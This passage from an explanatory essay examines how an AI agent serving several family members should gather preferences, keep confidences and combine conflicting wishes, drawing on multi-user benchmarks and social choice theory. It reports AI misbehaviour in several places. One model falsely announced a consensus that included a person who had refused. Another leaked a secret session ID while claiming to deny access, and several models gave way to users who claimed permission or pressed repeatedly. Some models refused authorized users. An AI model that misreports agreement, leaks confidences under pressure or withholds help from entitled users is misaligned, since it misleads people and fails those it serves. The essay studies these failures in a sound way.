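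These models are old, and current ones would probably score higher. When real people played one colleague in each of 100 tasks, the agent scored 50, compared with 44 when all the colleagues were simulated, so the simulated colleagues seem to have been realistic enough. But the colleagues in PeopleJoin only supplied facts, and the agent didn't have to find out what they wanted.

### Asking privately and recording the answers

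Suppose Ana writes "How about the lake?" in the family chat. Ben and Chloe would both rather go to the coast, but neither wants to spoil her idea, so they each reply that the lake is fine. The agent counts three people for the lake. If it had first asked each of them privately, it would have learned that two prefer the coast.

Members should share facts openly, unlike wishes, because others can correct them. If Ben thinks the ferry doesn't run in May, he should say so in front of everyone. A sensible procedure is therefore to collect wishes privately and facts openly, then show the whole group a summary that leaves out anything confidential. This advice is based more on reasoning than on experiments with AI agents. PeopleJoin couldn't test it, because its agent could only hold one-to-one conversations.

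The agent can usually send private questions to everyone at the same time, so nobody has to speak first. If the family prefers to talk it over together, the agent should invite Chloe to answer before her parents, since she is the most likely to go along with what they say. When one person's answer could rule out most of the options, it makes sense to ask that person earlier. If Ben is free on only one weekend in May, there is no point in asking Chloe about the other weekends.

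The agent also needs to know how much each wish matters. It should first separate limits that a plan must respect from wishes that can be traded against each other. It could then give each member ten points to spread over their wishes, or ask about trade-offs, such as whether Ana would drive an extra hour to be near water. Members can exaggerate to sway the result, however the agent records their answers.

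The scale also matters for the model. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents scheduling meetings often treated inconvenience ratings of 1, 2 and 3 as much the same, so the researchers switched to 1, 10 and 100. An agent's notes on members' wishes should likewise make large differences obvious.

The family's record might look like this:

| Member | Answer | Limit or wish | Strength | Who may know |
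| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Near a lake | Wish | 6 of 10 points | Everyone |
| Ana | A short drive | Wish | 4 of 10 points | Everyone |
| Chloe | Tournament on May 16 and 17 | Limit | Must respect | Everyone |
| Chloe | A room of her own | Wish | 7 of 10 points | Only the agent |
| Ben | No answer yet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Each entry should also be dated and show whether the member said it or the agent inferred it. If Ana writes that Chloe would love the lake, the agent knows only what Ana believes and still has to ask Chloe.

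The agent can stop asking about wishes when no likely answer would improve the plan enough to justify another question. Suppose a lake hotel is worth 24 points to the family and a cottage 20. There is a 30% chance that Chloe wants to bring a friend, which only the cottage allows. If that is worth six points to her, the cottage rises to 26, two more than the hotel. Asking her is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, so the agent should ask if the annoyance of being interrupted amounts to less than that. If bringing a friend is worth only three points, the cottage still trails and her answer wouldn't change the plan. This rule doesn't cover allergies or whether each person wants to come at all, which the agent should ask about even when it is fairly sure of the answer.

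### Silence, deference and repetition

An agent in a hurry may treat silence as consent. Suppose it proposes a date and thinks there is a 70% chance that Chloe is happy with it. If she is happy, she answers 60% of the time. If she isn't, she answers only 30% of the time, because she doesn't like to say no to her mother. After she has said nothing, the probability that she is happy is

*(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.28 / 0.49 ≈ 0.57*

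So her silence makes agreement less likely. The agent should record "no answer" as its own category, remind her, and make only bookings it can cancel until she replies.

Models can even overlook an explicit no. In a scheduling test by Yang and colleagues, a required attendee called Rupert told Llama 3 70B that Wednesday at 10:30 "just isn't possible for me". The model announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 and listed Rupert among those attending.

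Deference is harder to notice, because a member who goes along with the first speaker still gives an answer. "Fine with me" after someone else's proposal is weak evidence of a preference, so the agent can ask that person privately what they would have suggested if they had spoken first.

A talkative member can gain extra influence by repeating a wish. If Ben mentions fishing in six messages and Chloe mentions swimming in one, fishing takes up six times as much of the text the model reads. Yang and colleagues suspect that models favor assertive or frequent speakers, but didn't measure this. The safest approach is to plan from the record, with one entry for each wish of each member. Another message from Ben about fishing can then change his entry but can't add a second one, and writing it in capital letters doesn't give it more weight.

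### How much members have to reveal

People can often help a group plan without giving their reasons. Zou and colleagues measured how much calendar agents need to reveal about the people they represent. Each of five agents had a private calendar with 16 slots, and groups of three had to find a common slot for each of five new meetings. Some entries could be moved, with a low, medium or high penalty. Each entry also had a private description, such as an appointment at a clinic, which the other agents never needed to know.

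The measure of lost privacy starts with an outsider who thinks each slot is equally likely to be free or busy, and adds up how far the outsider's estimates move from there. If Ben's agent becomes certain that Chloe is busy on Saturday at 3:00, the agent's estimate goes from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.5 to the total.

For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary programs with fixed rules and no language model. When the costs of moving entries varied, the results were as follows:

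| What the program reveals | Meetings scheduled | Unnecessary disruption | Privacy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cost of every slot, to one organizer | 100% | 0.32 | 12.40 |
| A wide range of offers with scores | 99% | 0.46 | 23.55 |
| Only whether each proposed slot is acceptable | 63% | 3.64 | 0.08 |
| A very narrow range of offers | 49% | 2.08 | 0.00 |

The programs that revealed almost nothing failed to schedule a large share of the meetings. Giving one organizer a rating of each slot's inconvenience was enough to schedule them all, and the program that revealed nearly twice as much did no better. A family's agents could likewise send one planner these ratings without the reasons behind them.

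Seven AI models scheduled between 77% and 84% of their meetings in the same setting. The researchers found no case of a model revealing a private description, but some models withheld too much. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints only 6% of the time, compared with 29% for the other models. It caused the most unnecessary disruption and was involved in the most uneven sharing of the burden. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its calendar by the privacy measure, yet caused the least disruption, so what a model reveals matters as well as how much. Sending more messages didn't reliably help.

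The privacy figures for AI models come from asking the agents what they had learned. Zou and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound. The figures aren't comparable with those for the programs. The test also assumes that everyone reports their costs truthfully.

### One agent with several people to obey

A shared agent hears what every member tells it, so it has to decide whose instructions to follow and what to pass on. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, to test these decisions. The agent tries to maximize the same weighted sum of members' utilities as before, but each utility now also depends on that person's private information and level of authority. Under two strict rules, the agent may not satisfy one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorizes.

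The benchmark has three tests, each with its own fixed way of weighing people:

- **Instructions.** Between 2 and 10 users send requests to an agent, and the higher authority wins any conflict. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to work on a new model, while an engineer asks to continue. One score measures whether the agent picks the right requests, and another whether it carries them out correctly.
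- **Access control.** The agent guards restricted information, such as salaries, and has a list of who may see it. Other users try to obtain it over several rounds, some by claiming to have permission, pressing for a quick answer or playing a role. The privacy score falls when the agent gives in, and the usefulness score falls when it fails an authorized user.
- **Meetings.** Everyone counts equally, and the time must suit all required attendees. In half of the 216 scenarios, people state their availability at the start. In the other half, they reveal some of their constraints only later, so the agent has to ask.

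The table shows six of the 26 models, with all scores out of 100:

| Model | Picks the right requests | Carries them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
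| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never gave in to an unauthorized user, but it failed authorized users about 40% of the time. A family's agent with this problem might refuse to give Ana the door code for her own cottage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed authorized users less often but gave in to unauthorized ones more often. GLM-5.3 came close to both refusing unauthorized users and serving authorized ones well, so an agent can keep secrets without failing authorized users so often.

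**Conflicts.** Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conflict may not be the whole reason. The researchers also gave four models one user's request at a time, keeping only the users with top authority from the conflict scenarios. Their figures make it possible to compare the two falls:

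| Model | Fall in accuracy from agreement to conflict | Same comparison, one user's request at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 points | 20.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 points | 8.7 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.8 points | none (a rise of 4.3 points) |

The two stronger models show most or all of the same drop even when there is nobody to disagree with, which suggests that the requests themselves were harder in the conflict scenarios. Disagreement itself seems to have hurt the two weaker models' performance.

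Some models protected privacy less well in later rounds. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 within five rounds. In one conversation, it refused an unauthorized request and then, under a pretext, gave out the secret session ID while still saying that it couldn't allow access.

The presence of other users had no consistent effect on leaks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell 20.2 points over a conversation with several users, but only 6.6 points when the attacker was the only user. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when other users were present, but leaked in 32% of its conversations with the attacker alone. An agent's refusal to reveal a confidence once is therefore weak evidence that it will keep refusing as the questions continue.

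Even the best model, GLM-5.3, failed in a fifth of the meeting-scheduling scenarios. It succeeded in 85.2% of cases when people stated their availability at the start and in 75.0% when it had to find out more. The greatest difficulty was keeping track of several people. When one organizer answered for everybody, with the same constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models compared. Models also did worse with larger groups.

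When the researchers added a register of each user's identity and authority to the prompt, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B but fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 6.7 points when people with junior job titles had the most authority, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles. An agent might similarly defer to Chloe's parents even when the family has let her choose the destination.

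The users, companies and secrets in Muses-Bench are all invented. Human raters mostly found a sample of 60 cases plausible, but using a different model to play the users lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points. The results don't cover some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Because the weights are fixed in advance, the benchmark tests whether a model follows a given rule, which is easier than finding a fair one. Yang and colleagues say they don't recommend their fixed hierarchy for real use. They think authority should come from ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest an agent's decisions.

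### What developers tell their models about authority

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains a "chain of command", which gives every instruction an authority level that helps settle conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organized around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

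According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new subsection of the Model Spec explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company treats it as the final authority on the subject. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users.

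These roles separate a company from its customers, but Ana, Ben and Chloe are all end users, so their roles don't settle whose instructions should prevail when they disagree. The developer of a family assistant can settle this with its own instructions. Following the advice of Yang and colleagues, the developer would do better to assign authority by subject than to rank the family from top to bottom. Ana and Ben might decide together about shared money, while Chloe decides about her own free time.

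In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Two users with equal authority who want opposite things would be a difficult case.

OpenAI's values include honesty, which means the model should be truthful about what it knows and does. This seems to allow it to keep Ben's secret, but not to invent a story to protect it.

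### Keeping confidences in a shared memory

A household assistant may have to keep a confidence for months. *GATEMEM* (2026) is a benchmark for agents whose memory several people share. Its household part has 23 long episodes, each with about 224 turns and ten people, such as partners, teenagers, grandparents, nannies, cleaners and technicians. The agent learns door codes, care routines and payment arrangements, and some of this information changes along the way. It then faces 184 questions on each of three abilities:

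- **Usefulness.** The agent should give an authorized person a complete and current answer.
- **Access control.** It should withhold information from someone who has a plausible reason to ask but no right to know. Many of these questions are indirect. For example, someone may ask only whether a certain record exists.
- **Forgetting.** After a request to delete something, the agent should not repeat, confirm or reconstruct it.

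If *U* is the share of useful answers, *A* the share of access violations and *F* the share of failures to forget, the combined score is

*U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)*

An agent that refuses everything therefore scores zero. For all six models, the highest household score came from putting the recorded history directly into the prompt:

| Model, with the history in its prompt | Useful answers | Access violations | Failures to forget | Combined score |
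| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.3% | 17.9% | 2.2% | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.8% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 65.8% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 29.5 |

Even the best of these systems mishandled more than one in six questions from people who had no right to the answer. In a subtle example from the medical part of the benchmark, a relative asked whether a patient was the one "with dermatology" or the one with a chart for a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system marked its reply as partly withheld, but the reply still confirmed the infection chart. At home, Ana might ask whether Ben's Tuesday appointment is with the dentist or the bank, and an agent that chose either one would be answering her.

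Searching the memory for relevant passages, instead of reading all of it, made answers less useful. With GPT-5.4, an ordinary search gave useful answers to 51.1% of the household questions and led to access violations in 19.0%. A search that took permissions into account reduced violations to 14.7% but also cut useful answers to 39.1%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the search that took permissions into account made answers less useful without reducing violations.

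The benchmark is easier than family life in two ways. The agent always knows who is asking, which it wouldn't if Chloe picked up her father's phone. And the forgetting test covers only what the agent says, so deleted information could still be stored on a server.

*AIM* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the search can't reach a private memory unless its owner is asking. That would stop the agent from quoting Ben's messages when Ana asks a question. But if the agent also planned the weekend without access to those messages, it could propose something Ben had already ruled out.

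### When Ben says that money is short

Ben writes to the agent privately that money is short. The weekend mustn't cost more than €600, and he doesn't want Ana and Chloe to know. The agent has found three places to stay, with these values to the family if price is left aside:

| Plan | Price | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake hotel | €900 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| Cottage | €550 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
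| Campsite | €250 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

The agent may propose the cottage or the campsite, and the cottage is better. It can truthfully describe the price, the kitchen and the drive. It shouldn't say that Ben has set a limit or pretend that the hotel is full.

Ana may still work out the secret. She knows that everyone liked the sound of the hotel. Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that money is short. She expects the agent to propose the cottage for certain if it is, and only 5% of the time if it isn't. Once she sees the proposal, the probability becomes

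*0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69*

The agent has kept quiet, but Ana is now fairly sure that someone has secretly set a spending limit. She also knows who it is, because Chloe isn't paying and Ana hasn't set a limit herself.

In general, a plan multiplies the odds that a secret exists by

*P(plan | secret) / P(plan | no secret)*

The plan reveals nothing only if this ratio is 1, meaning the agent was just as likely to propose the same plan without the secret. So if Ben's limit changes the agent's proposal, the agent can't perfectly hide that limit from someone who knows how it chooses.

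The agent can, however, choose in a way that makes the limit matter less often. Suppose the family agreed long ago that the agent should always recommend the cheapest plan within five points of the best. The cottage is four points behind the hotel and the campsite is eight behind, so the agent would recommend the cottage whether or not Ben had written. The ratio is 1, and Ana learns nothing. The drawback is that the family sometimes gets a slightly worse weekend than it could have afforded. And if Ben could spend only €300, the agent would still have to recommend the campsite, and Ana would notice.

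The agent could also show all three plans every time, without a recommendation. The list is then the same with or without the secret, and Ben can argue for the cottage himself. But if Ana and Chloe choose the hotel, he will have to say something.

Before every trip, the agent could also privately ask all members for the most they would spend. This works better in bigger groups because a low limit is harder to trace. In this family it can only have come from Ben, but in a team of ten it could have come from any of nine colleagues.

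The replies to Ana's questions need the same care as the plan. They should follow standing rules, because an unusual reply is itself a clue:

| What Ana asks | What the agent may say | What would give Ben away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why it didn't recommend the hotel | The cottage is the cheapest plan within five points of the best | The hotel is over the limit |
| Whether Ben has mentioned money | It never says whether anyone has told it something privately | It can't discuss that, if on other days it would just say no |
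| Whether the family can afford the hotel | It always leaves shared spending for Ana and Ben to agree on | She had better ask Ben, if it has never said so before |

Timing can also reveal the secret. If the agent recommended the hotel on Monday and switches to the cottage on Tuesday, right after Ben has been on his phone, no standing rule will explain the change. It should then check with Ben before it proposes anything new. He may let it mention a €600 limit without giving a name or a reason, or he may decide to tell Ana himself.

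The hardest case is when Ana is about to pay a nonrefundable €900 hotel bill from their joint account. She is also a principal, and the money is hers too. The agent should immediately ask Ben either to tell her himself or to let it tell her that there is a limit. If he refuses, it should at least not make the booking or tell her they can afford the hotel, even though she may guess why. Ben should have known this before he confided in the agent, so an agent that accepts confidences should tell every member at the start that it will keep their wishes and reasons private, but won't help one of them spend shared money under a false impression.

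## Combining preferences that conflict

An agent that knows what everyone wants still has to turn several sets of wishes into one plan. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing a summer holiday. Each has scored three options from 0 to 10, where 0 is as good as not going away with the family at all:

| Holiday | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |

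An aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one choice. Such rules are the subject of social choice theory, which List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes as the study of collective decision procedures. Six common rules give three different answers here:

| Rule | How it works | P | Q | R | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | Compares options in pairs and counts who prefers which | Beats Q and R | Beats R | Loses to both | P |
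| Borda | Gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third | 4 | 3 | 2 | P |
| Sum | Adds the scores | 19 | 18 | 15 | P |
| Product (Nash) | Multiplies the scores | 80 | 196 | 125 | Q |
| Sum with a floor | Drops any option that someone scores below 4, then adds | Out | 18 | 15 | Q |
| Worst-off | Looks only at the lowest score | 1 | 4 | 5 | R |

### What each rule assumes

Majority and Borda need only rankings, which are easy to collect, but rankings don't show how much anyone minds an option. P would still win the majority vote whether Chloe scored it 4.9 or it made her ill.

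Adding scores works only if a point means the same thing for everyone. If Chloe scores cautiously and her points should count double, the totals become 20 for P, 22 for Q and 20 for R, so Q wins. The agent could instead rescale each member's scores to the same total, which puts Q first and P last. But rescaling assumes that Chloe cares as much about the choice as Ana does, and her low scores may mean that she cares less.

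The worst-off rule also requires comparing people, but only to identify who is doing worst. It would choose R even over a holiday that gave Ana and Ben 10 each and Chloe 4.9. When two options tie on the lowest score, a refinement called leximin compares their second-lowest scores, and so on.

### The product and the outside option

The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950. Nash asked what two people should agree on if each has something to fall back on, and set four conditions:

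- No other possible agreement is better for both.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Changing the units of one person's scores makes no difference.
- Removing options that they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four, and it extends to larger groups. For each person, subtract the value of their outside option, and then multiply the gains:

*(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)*

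Here *u* is a member's score for the plan and *d* is their outside option. Doubling all of Chloe's scores doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. This helps when nobody knows whether the members' points are comparable.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) instead gives a simpler formula, the geometric mean of the scores. This mean ranks the holidays in the same order as the product in the table. Both implicitly set everyone's outside option to zero.

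Now suppose a friend's parents have invited Chloe to spend the same week with them, which she would score 3. The others' outside options still score 0.

| Holiday | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Chloe's gain | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 8 | −2 | Out |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 1 | 49 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 |

P drops out because Chloe would rather go with her friend, and R now narrowly beats Q. The switch happens when her outside option reaches about 2.96, so the agent would need to know its value quite precisely. Nash's theory also allows lotteries, and a coin toss between Q and R does better than either, with average gains of 6, 6 and 1.5 and a product of 54.

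The invitation improved Chloe's position even though her opinion of the three holidays hadn't changed. That seems right for business partners who could each walk away, but more doubtful in a family, where a teenager's alternatives depend largely on her parents. The rule also gives her a reason to exaggerate how much she would enjoy the week with her friend.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a sensible group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out the requirements:

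- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

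Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting can't settle on a choice when the group's preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three holidays P, Q, R from best to worst, Ben ranks them Q, R, P, and Chloe ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Whichever holiday the agent proposes, a majority would prefer another one.

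Borda never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. Suppose the family starts from the original scores and adds two more holidays, S and T. Ana and Ben rank both below R, and Chloe ranks them between Q and P. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, P gets 8, Q gets 9, R gets 8, S gets 4 and T gets 1. Q now wins instead of P, even though nobody has changed their mind about P or Q. All three family members prefer Q to both new options.

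This is probably the theorem's most practical lesson for a family with an assistant, because the agent usually draws up the list of options, and under some rules it can change the winner by adding holidays that nobody would choose. Individual decisions can still go well. With the family's actual rankings, for example, majority voting gives a clear order with no cycle.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

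A family choosing a holiday rarely needs to rank all the options, because it only has to pick one. *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) presents the corresponding result for single choices, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1973 and 1975. It concerns strategyproof rules, under which nobody can ever get an outcome they truly prefer by misreporting their preferences (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026).

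The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any rankings, always pick exactly one option and don't use chance. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, meaning no one can gain by misreporting their ranking, then it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favorite among the options that can win.

In the Borda vote with five holidays, Ana can change the result by misreporting her preferences. She wants P, but Q is winning by 9 points to 8. If she falsely ranks S and T above Q, Q falls to 7 points and P wins.

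Scores don't solve this, because Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers procedures that don't use rankings. If the scores are added up, Chloe can raise her score for R from 5 to 10, and R then beats P by 20 points to 19. If everyone copies her and gives their favorite 10 and the rest 0, P gets 20, R gets 10 and Q gets 0, so the scores no longer show that Q was a compromise all three could have accepted.

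The theorem shows only that somebody could gain by lying in some situation. To do so, Ana has to know roughly how the others will answer, and she won't if the agent collects wishes privately. Many families also wouldn't bother to cheat over a holiday. The problem seems more serious in a company, where the same colleagues compete for the same budget every quarter and soon learn how the rule behaves.

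### Ways around the theorems

Adding up people's scores avoids the problem in Arrow's theorem but not the one in Gibbard's. The sum meets the equivalents of all five of Arrow's requirements if points are comparable between people. Majority voting between two options avoids both problems, but someone first has to reduce the list to two, and the choice of which two to keep can decide the outcome.

Restricting the possible preferences helps with both theorems. Suppose the options lie along a line, as departure times do, and each member likes a time less the further it is from their favorite. If Ana wants to leave at 8:00, Ben at 9:00 and Chloe at 11:00, the agent can choose the middle time, 9:00. A majority prefers 9:00 to any other time, and Chloe can't move the choice closer to 11:00 by asking for noon.

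However, honest answers can still lead to a result that is bad for one person. The three holidays fit on such a line in the order P, Q, R. The favorites are P, P and R, so the middle favorite is P, which Chloe scores 1.

Side payments can help Chloe more. If points convert into money or favors at the same rate for everyone, the family could choose P and have Ana give Chloe 3 points' worth and Ben give her 1. Ana and Ben would then have 7 points each, and Chloe would have 5. Nobody would be worse off than under Q or R, and Chloe would be better off than under Q.

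Payments can also encourage honesty. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, members pay for whatever loss their participation causes the others. Ana pays 2, because without her the agent would have picked Q, giving Ben and Chloe 11 points instead of 9. If Chloe exaggerated to get R, she would gain 4 but pay 8, the loss to her parents. But the money has to go outside the group, for example to charity, because sharing it among the members could give them new reasons to lie. Few families would accept such charges from their assistant.

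The agent could also draw one member's name at random and follow that person's wishes, so nobody gains by lying about their preferences. P would then have a two-thirds chance of being chosen, R one-third, and Q none. Over many decisions, members can also take turns or trade one choice for another.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. It starts from three conditions:

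1. Each member chooses between risky prospects consistently, by the standard axioms of expected utility.
2. The group's choices follow the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Only members' expected utilities can affect the ranking, because of the third condition. The second condition requires the group to value a coin toss between two plans at the average of the plans' values.

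The sum passes this test, but the product does not. A coin toss between P and R gives average scores of 7.5, 6.5 and 3. These add up to 17, which is halfway between 19 and 15, but they multiply to about 146, which is well above 102.5, the midpoint of 80 and 125.

Harsanyi also proposed a thought experiment, which in this case means choosing the holiday without knowing whether you will be Ana, Ben or Chloe, with an equal chance of being each. The average score is 6.3 points for P, 6 for Q and 5 for R, so someone who maximizes expected utility would pick P.

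There are several objections:

- The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Equal weights require a further argument and a way to compare one person's points with another's.
- It puts no value on a fair procedure. Suppose there is one concert ticket, worth 10 to either Ana or Chloe. The sum is 10 if the agent gives it to Ana, 10 if it gives it to Chloe and 10 if it tosses a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer.
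- The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their own position would protect themselves against the worst one, and so would not gamble on a one-in-three chance of being Chloe at P. Harsanyi answered that such extreme caution is irrational, since it would rule out accepting even a tiny risk for a large benefit.
- The scores describe choices under risk, and the economist Amartya Sen doubted that they also measure well-being. If well-being were the square root of each score, the totals would be 6.99 for P, 7.29 for Q and 6.71 for R.

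The last objection matters most for an AI agent. For Harsanyi's argument to apply, Ana's score of 7 for Q has to mean that she would be as happy with Q as with a lottery offering a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of R. Hardly anyone who types a number from 0 to 10 has thought about that. The argument supports adding utilities well, but it supports adding the scores that a family types into an app much less.

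### When a machine learns what people want

A machine that helps people often has to infer what they want from their actions. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a machine acts for a person whose goals it doesn't know at first. When there is only one person, the two share a goal, so the person has good reason to teach the machine honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies what changes when the machine serves several people. The machine tries to maximize their combined payoff, but each person cares about their own.

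Suppose an agent learns the right temperature for the living room by averaging what people set. Ana wants 18°C and Ben wants 22°C. If both are honest, they get 20°C. But if Ben sets the dial to 26°C while the agent is learning, the average is 22°C, exactly what he wants. His best setting is twice his ideal minus Ana's setting. Ana can respond by setting the dial to 10°C, and soon the agent can learn very little from their settings about what they want.

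Fickinger and colleagues used the same formula in a simulation. Two people each showed a robot one path across a small grid, and the robot used a standard learning method to infer a single goal from both paths. When the two people's goals overlapped, the second person did best by showing an honest path. When the goals had nothing in common, the researchers found a misleading path that served the second person better.

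They also applied Gibbard's theorem to this kind of learning. If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the machine does afterward, only two kinds of deterministic procedure give each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do. One kind allows only two outcomes, and the other lets one person decide.

People have less reason to give misleading demonstrations when they have to accept the results. Suppose an agent is learning which of three restaurants to order from, and the family's scores for them match those for the holidays. On some evenings the agent orders from whichever restaurant Chloe picks. Her favorite scores 5 and her second choice 4, so she loses at least 1 point each time she picks falsely. To make another restaurant look like her favorite, she has to pick falsely on about half of her evenings. She could gain at most 5 points when the agent later chooses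 once for everybody, so if she has more than 10 evenings of her own, she loses more by lying than she could gain.

In general, Fickinger and colleagues show that honesty is the best strategy if each person makes more than *2C/ε* choices, where *C* is an upper limit on anyone's best score and *ε* is the smallest gap between a favorite and the next best option. The machine then picks the most common favorite. This method isn't a dictatorship and allows more than two outcomes, but the theorem doesn't apply because the demonstrations have consequences for the people who give them. A later version by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) achieves the same kind of honesty when people first do some useful work themselves and the robot then adds to it.

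The method needs many choices, which is a serious limitation. If the agent orders dinner on 50 later evenings instead of one, the possible gain from lying is 50 times as large, and Chloe would need more than 500 evenings of her own to be sure that lying wouldn't benefit her. With shorter trials, the method reduces manipulation but doesn't eliminate it. Fickinger and colleagues found that, with three voters, three options and a trial as long as the period that follows, voting by demonstration removed the opportunity to manipulate in one-ninth of all possible cases.

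When people choose honestly, the agent also learns only their favorites. Ana and Ben would always pick P and Chloe would always pick R, so the agent would never learn that Q is an acceptable compromise. The researchers propose carrying out a person's choice only if that person hasn't picked it before, which pushes people to also reveal their second and third choices. With *M* options, the best possible total is then at most on the order of *√(M log M)* times the total the agent achieves.

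People have the same incentive to misreport when their ratings train a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how raters could do this to steer a model toward their own views, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that they have a reason to do so when training in effect applies the Borda rule.

### What people choose for a group

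Theory can't say which rule a family would find reasonable. Masthoff, in *Group modeling* (2004), studied this with a table of three viewers' ratings for ten video clips, five of which appear here:

| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Sum | Product | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 630 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 648 | 8 |
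| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | 5 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 210 | 3 |

In the first experiment, 39 computing students chose which clips the three viewers should watch together if they had time for one, two, and so on up to seven. Almost everyone chose F first, which ties with E on the sum of ratings but has a higher lowest rating. Seven students' choices matched the sum rule throughout. Five students matched the worst-off rule and six more nearly did, while another five matched the sum rule with a floor. Nobody repeatedly picked the clip with the most first-choice votes.

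Many students clearly wanted to avoid making anyone miserable. Some chose equality even when it helped nobody. Eight picked G before a clip that all three viewers had rated at least as highly (6, 9 and 7). Half the students learned that Adam was an 81-year-old grandfather, but this didn't significantly change their choices.

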